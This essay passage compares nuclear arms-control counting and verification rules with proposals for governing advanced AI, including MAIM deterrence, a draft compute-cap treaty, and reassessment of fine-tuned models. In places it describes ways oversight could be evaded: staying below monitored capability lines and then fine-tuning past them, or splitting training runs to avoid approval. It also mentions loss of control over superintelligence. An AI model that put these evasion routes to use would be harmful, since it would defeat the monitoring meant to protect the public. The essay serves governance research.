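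Older treaties tended to count missiles by what they had done in tests. Under SALT II, once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted towards a separate limit of 1,200, even if some of the missiles carried only one warhead. The treaty also barred existing ICBMs from carrying more warheads than they had carried in tests. The Minuteman III had flown with seven but never entered service with more than three, and the United States promised to keep it at three.

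START I, signed in 1991, generally counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had flown with. Its *Throw-Weight Protocol* also required a new missile's flight tests to demonstrate at least the maximum load that, by calculation, it could carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres for a submarine missile. So a country couldn't make a missile look weaker by testing it only with light loads.

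New START counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. NTI's *New START Treaty* explains that inspectors could count them on one missile at a time, and that the host could keep them covered. The limits were 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Warheads in storage didn't count. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it carried, although SALT II had allowed existing American types up to 20 long-range cruise missiles each. The Arms Control Association puts the reduction from START I's limit of 6,000 warheads at 74%, but the two treaties counted warheads differently.

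Suppose a country has 100 missiles that each carry four warheads but could carry eight. Under a treaty limit of 400 warheads, it can keep every missile if only deployed warheads count. If the treaty instead counts the warheads the missiles could carry, the total is 800, and the country must scrap half its missiles.

People who favour counting deployed warheads argue that these are the ones available for a surprise attack. Removing warheads from missiles also improves crisis stability, as the earlier example of one and ten warheads per missile shows. A country has less reason to remove them if the treaty doesn't count the removal as a reduction. Keeping warheads in reserve can also make reductions easier to accept, because a government that can put them back on its missiles takes less risk by cutting the number deployed.

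However, the improvement lasts only until someone puts the warheads back. If both rivals have large reserves, a crisis could start a race to reload, and the side that finishes first might gain an advantage. Counting actual warheads also requires inspectors. In January 2023 the US government said that Russia was breaking New START by refusing inspections, and three weeks later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Without inspections, the United States could still count silos and submarines from space, but it was much harder to know how many warheads each missile carried. It would have lost less information under a rule that counted how many warheads each missile could carry. A sensible treaty could use both counts, with a lower limit on deployed warheads and a higher one on what the missiles could carry.

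### Countries that could build a bomb quickly

A similar dispute concerns countries that have no nuclear weapons but have much of the technology to make them, a condition called nuclear latency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons but doesn't ban them from enriching uranium, under inspection, for power stations. The centrifuges used for this can also enrich uranium to the level a bomb needs. Japan, for example, has enrichment technology and a stock of plutonium but no nuclear weapons.

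Counting every such country as a nuclear power would exaggerate the danger, since many have no plan to build a bomb and would still need to design and assemble one. But ignoring latency until a country has a weapon leaves others little time to respond and may tempt a rival to attack before the bomb is ready.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. The estimate covered only the time to produce the material, and it depended on inspectors knowing about all the centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits.

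## How far the weapons comparison fits AI models

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually mean the race to build far more powerful models, rather than improvements to existing ones. The best-known example is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which models the rivalry between AI powers on nuclear deterrence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Superintelligence, in their definition, is AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

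1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop any bid for superintelligence, whichever outcome they expect.
4. They also have the means, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
5. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from making the bid, so it holds back.

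Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack the victim can hardly miss, sabotage has to happen before a project succeeds, so rivals need to judge how close it is.

Critics doubt that states could deter each other from developing advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence requires, starting with clear red lines that rivals can monitor, such as training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. The deterring state also needs the ability and the will to carry out a sufficiently large threat, and the other side has to respond to incentives as expected. Upgrades make the hacking line harder to monitor, because a government could train a model that stays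 below it, then cross it with a few days of fine-tuning or a better scaffold. A rival watching for large training runs would miss this.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives its author's view rather than the institute's, identifies a related assumption that there is some level of progress others can detect and stop in time. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the key decision-makers must already believe in the threat for it to work, and that any such arrangement is probably temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. But it accepts that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, and that deterrence might buy time for safety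 research.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states can't rely on promises. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research and development entirely without people, unlike today's AI-assisted research.

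The first reply explains why a state might want to sabotage a rival, but not how it would know when to do it. The second makes the problem easier, since rivals could ignore most upgrades and watch for full automation. But full automation might begin with a better scaffold for an existing model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based partly on what it expected from future models. A foreign intelligence service would have even less information.

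### A draft treaty that limits further training

A treaty could give rivals something more definite to check. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted one that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A later draft also sets a separate limit on training after pre-training. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until they can make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

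| Training run | Computation (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Over 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Either kind | From 10^22 up to those limits | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Either kind | Under 10^22 | No oversight |

The coalition's technical body could make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

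The limit on further training is lower because powerful models already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop large modifications. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training, including an upgrade by its original developer.

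The draft treaty's limit is much stricter than the European one-third rule. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations, so a downstream modifier would need roughly 1.7 × 10^24 to pass a third of that. The treaty would prohibit a run 17 times smaller. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their top speed, could reach that limit in under three hours.

Inspectors would check compliance mainly by controlling the chips:

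1. Governments locate specialised AI chips and put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities.
2. Before a run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer gives inspectors supervised access to its code and data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods from an approved list.
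3. During the run, inspectors can obtain copies of the model, and the technical body can order a pause if worrying abilities appear.
4. Cameras, measurements of power use and repeats of declared work help show that the chips aren't doing anything else.

Slower connections between chips could also help, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. The distinction between training and running a model may be less useful for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into running the model to generate attempts.

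The treaty would be better at stopping new models than at stopping further training of existing ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would need two years to reach 10^24 operations but only 7.3 days to reach 10^22. At that rate, a group with such a cluster could break the post-training limit of 10^23 operations in about 73 days.

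Most fine-tuning would fall far below all of these limits. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10^18 operations per pass, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. That is about 1/1,700 of the amount that requires approval. The upgrade that took the hypothetical hacking model from 40 to 65 could easily be this small. Prompting doesn't count as training, so the limits wouldn't apply to a better prompt or scaffold, though separate restrictions on research might.

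This makes the treaty a poor guide to when an ordinary model needs retesting, though it isn't a serious fault in a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before training it. They also warn that a much more effective way to use fine-tuning could endanger the agreement with little notice. Even ordinary progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

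### Lessons from nuclear verification

The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason to think that countries could verify limits on large training runs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures, although only a few countries are known to have attempted serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret while international inspectors were checking its declared facilities, and it ran part of the programme in buildings next to them.

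Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. In the nuclear case, governments accepted inspectors near secret centrifuges, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The preparation for AI would be substantial and would include finding ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. Baker's conclusion applies only to training on very large numbers of specialised chips, so it gives little reason to think inspectors could detect someone fine-tuning a downloaded model.

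### Small upgrades and a rival's fears

Halving a missile's miss distance can make it far more dangerous to a silo, and a modest gain in reliability can similarly make an AI model far more dangerous. If a hacking operation takes 20 independent steps, an upgrade that raises the model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% roughly triples its chance of completing the operation, from about 12% to 36%.

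A rival may also react to an upgrade that adds no dangerous ability. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that another country's model could disable its missile-warning system. It estimates that it would lose 100 units if this happened and 20 if it sabotaged the model. The expected loss from waiting is 10, so the government waits. News of an upgrade then raises its estimate of the chance to 25%, which raises the expected loss from waiting to 25 and makes sabotage look better. The upgrade may have improved only the model's legal drafting, but the government cannot tell.

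Hendrycks and colleagues warn that destabilising AI developments could upset the balance of power, and Scher and colleagues mention abilities that might undermine deterrence and encourage a first strike. Applying these warnings to a modest upgrade is an inference from the missile case. The inference is reasonable if the upgrade might threaten something a rival needs for its security, such as its warning systems or its ability to retaliate, but few upgrades plausibly do. Defenders can also fix software much faster than they can rebuild silos, if they know which flaw to fix.

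### Unused ability and reserve warheads

A model with a large elicitation gap resembles a missile that carries four warheads but has room for eight. Its score at release corresponds to the four warheads, and its score after strong fine-tuning corresponds to the eight it could carry. Baker compares tracking AI chips to tracking uranium, and Scher and colleagues want to limit chip production partly to prevent a "breakout", an attempt to build superintelligence before others can intervene. Those comparisons concern the equipment for making new models, and applying them to ability hidden in an existing model's weights goes a step further.

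This step suggests reporting two scores, much as a treaty could limit both the number of warheads on missiles and the number those missiles could carry. The hacking model's scores would be 40 as released and 65 after fine-tuning on a $20,000 budget. A third useful number is the lowest known cost of reaching the threshold, similar to estimates of how long Iran would need to produce material for a bomb. In the hacking example, that cost is at most $20,000, using fine-tuning. If a new method later lowers it to $500, the model may need reassessing even though its best score hasn't changed.

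However, a model's potential capability is much less certain than a missile's maximum load. Engineers can work out how many warheads fit on a missile, but any test of a model gives only a lower bound on what it could do. Loading warheads also takes time and access to guarded stores, whereas anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it unobserved. Counting only the released score would therefore be riskier for open-weight models than counting only deployed warheads was for missiles. The released score is more informative for a model that its developer hosts and can withdraw.

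### Permitted changes that add up

SALT II's fixed 1979 baseline stopped small changes from adding up unnoticed. The draft AI agreement's article on training has no equivalent and sets its limits for each run. Ten further runs of 9 × 10^22 operations would use 9 × 10^23, nine times the limit for a single run, although each would be legal. Inspectors would have to approve every one and could refuse when they noticed the pattern. Runs just under 10^22 wouldn't need approval, so a developer could do a hundred of them without oversight. That would probably stay within the article's numerical limits, even though it would violate the agreement's purpose.

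Neither Baker nor Scher and colleagues draw the comparison with SALT II. The comparison supports measuring each upgrade against the last fully assessed version, as the developers' rules discussed earlier do. The parallel is loose, however. Two increases in a missile's length can be added together, but two rounds of fine-tuning may improve different skills, and the second may undo some of the first. Several firms can also modify the same open-weight model in turn, whereas only the Soviet Union could alter a Soviet missile.

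### Where models differ from missiles

A country that develops a better fuze has to fit one to every warhead, but an improved model can be running in thousands of places within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the ease of copying models and the permanence of a public release as reasons to protect weights closely. The supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once, but a treaty that counted models, as SALT II counted launchers, would achieve little.

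Improvements to AI models are also easier to hide. A network of about 300 sensor stations monitors the world for nuclear tests and detected all six that North Korea announced. Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters particles that inspectors can find some distance away. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while research into how AI models work internally isn't yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Satellites can find a large data centre, but not a small fine-tuning run, which needs only a few chips.

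People can also apply a method to models that its inventor never worked on. The new Trident fuze improved one type of warhead, but a published scaffold may improve every leading model, including a rival's. This makes deterrence less relevant, because MAIM relies on threats against a state, and there may be nobody to threaten once thousands of people have the method. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the spread of dangerous AI to criminals and terrorists as a separate problem from rivalry between states.

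Like AI models, nuclear technology has civilian uses, and inspectors have monitored nuclear power stations for decades. They can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and compare the result with what a reactor or a bomb needs. No comparable test exists for a model that can both repair software and attack it, because the same improvement may help with both.

Another problem is what to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues compare computing power to the fissile material in a bomb, which influences its yield. The comparison fits pre-training better than fine-tuning, for the same reasons that computation is a poor legal test of small modifications. Benchmarks measure ability more directly. Baker gives one example of a rule that would stop a large training run when the model reached a set score for hacking ability. But a government that wanted to continue the run would have a reason to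 test less thoroughly.

### What this means for reassessing a model

The Iraqi case suggests that assessors shouldn't look only at what a developer declares. A company's tests of its own released model are like inspections of declared sites, and a more capable version may exist in its laboratory or on an outside user's computer. After the discovery in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. Broader powers to look for undeclared sites required new agreements with individual countries. Those agreements took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. A rule for reassessing models should therefore, from the start, allow evidence from outside the developer to trigger a new assessment, as the European Code of Practice does.

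The comparison with arms control also supports reassessing a model when someone gains the ability to improve it further, even if nobody has yet. Publishing the weights is the clearest case, and selling the model with a fine-tuning service is a milder one.

The weapons comparison helps little in estimating the danger of a particular fine-tune. An analyst who knows a missile's accuracy and yield and the strength of a silo can calculate a rough chance of destroying it, although Bunn and Tsipis showed how uncertain even that calculation was. For a model, no formula converts a rise of 25 points on 100 hacking tasks into the chance of a successful attack on a real hospital or power company. To estimate that chance, someone would have to test the fine-tuned model on realistic copies of their networks, with defenders trying to stop it.
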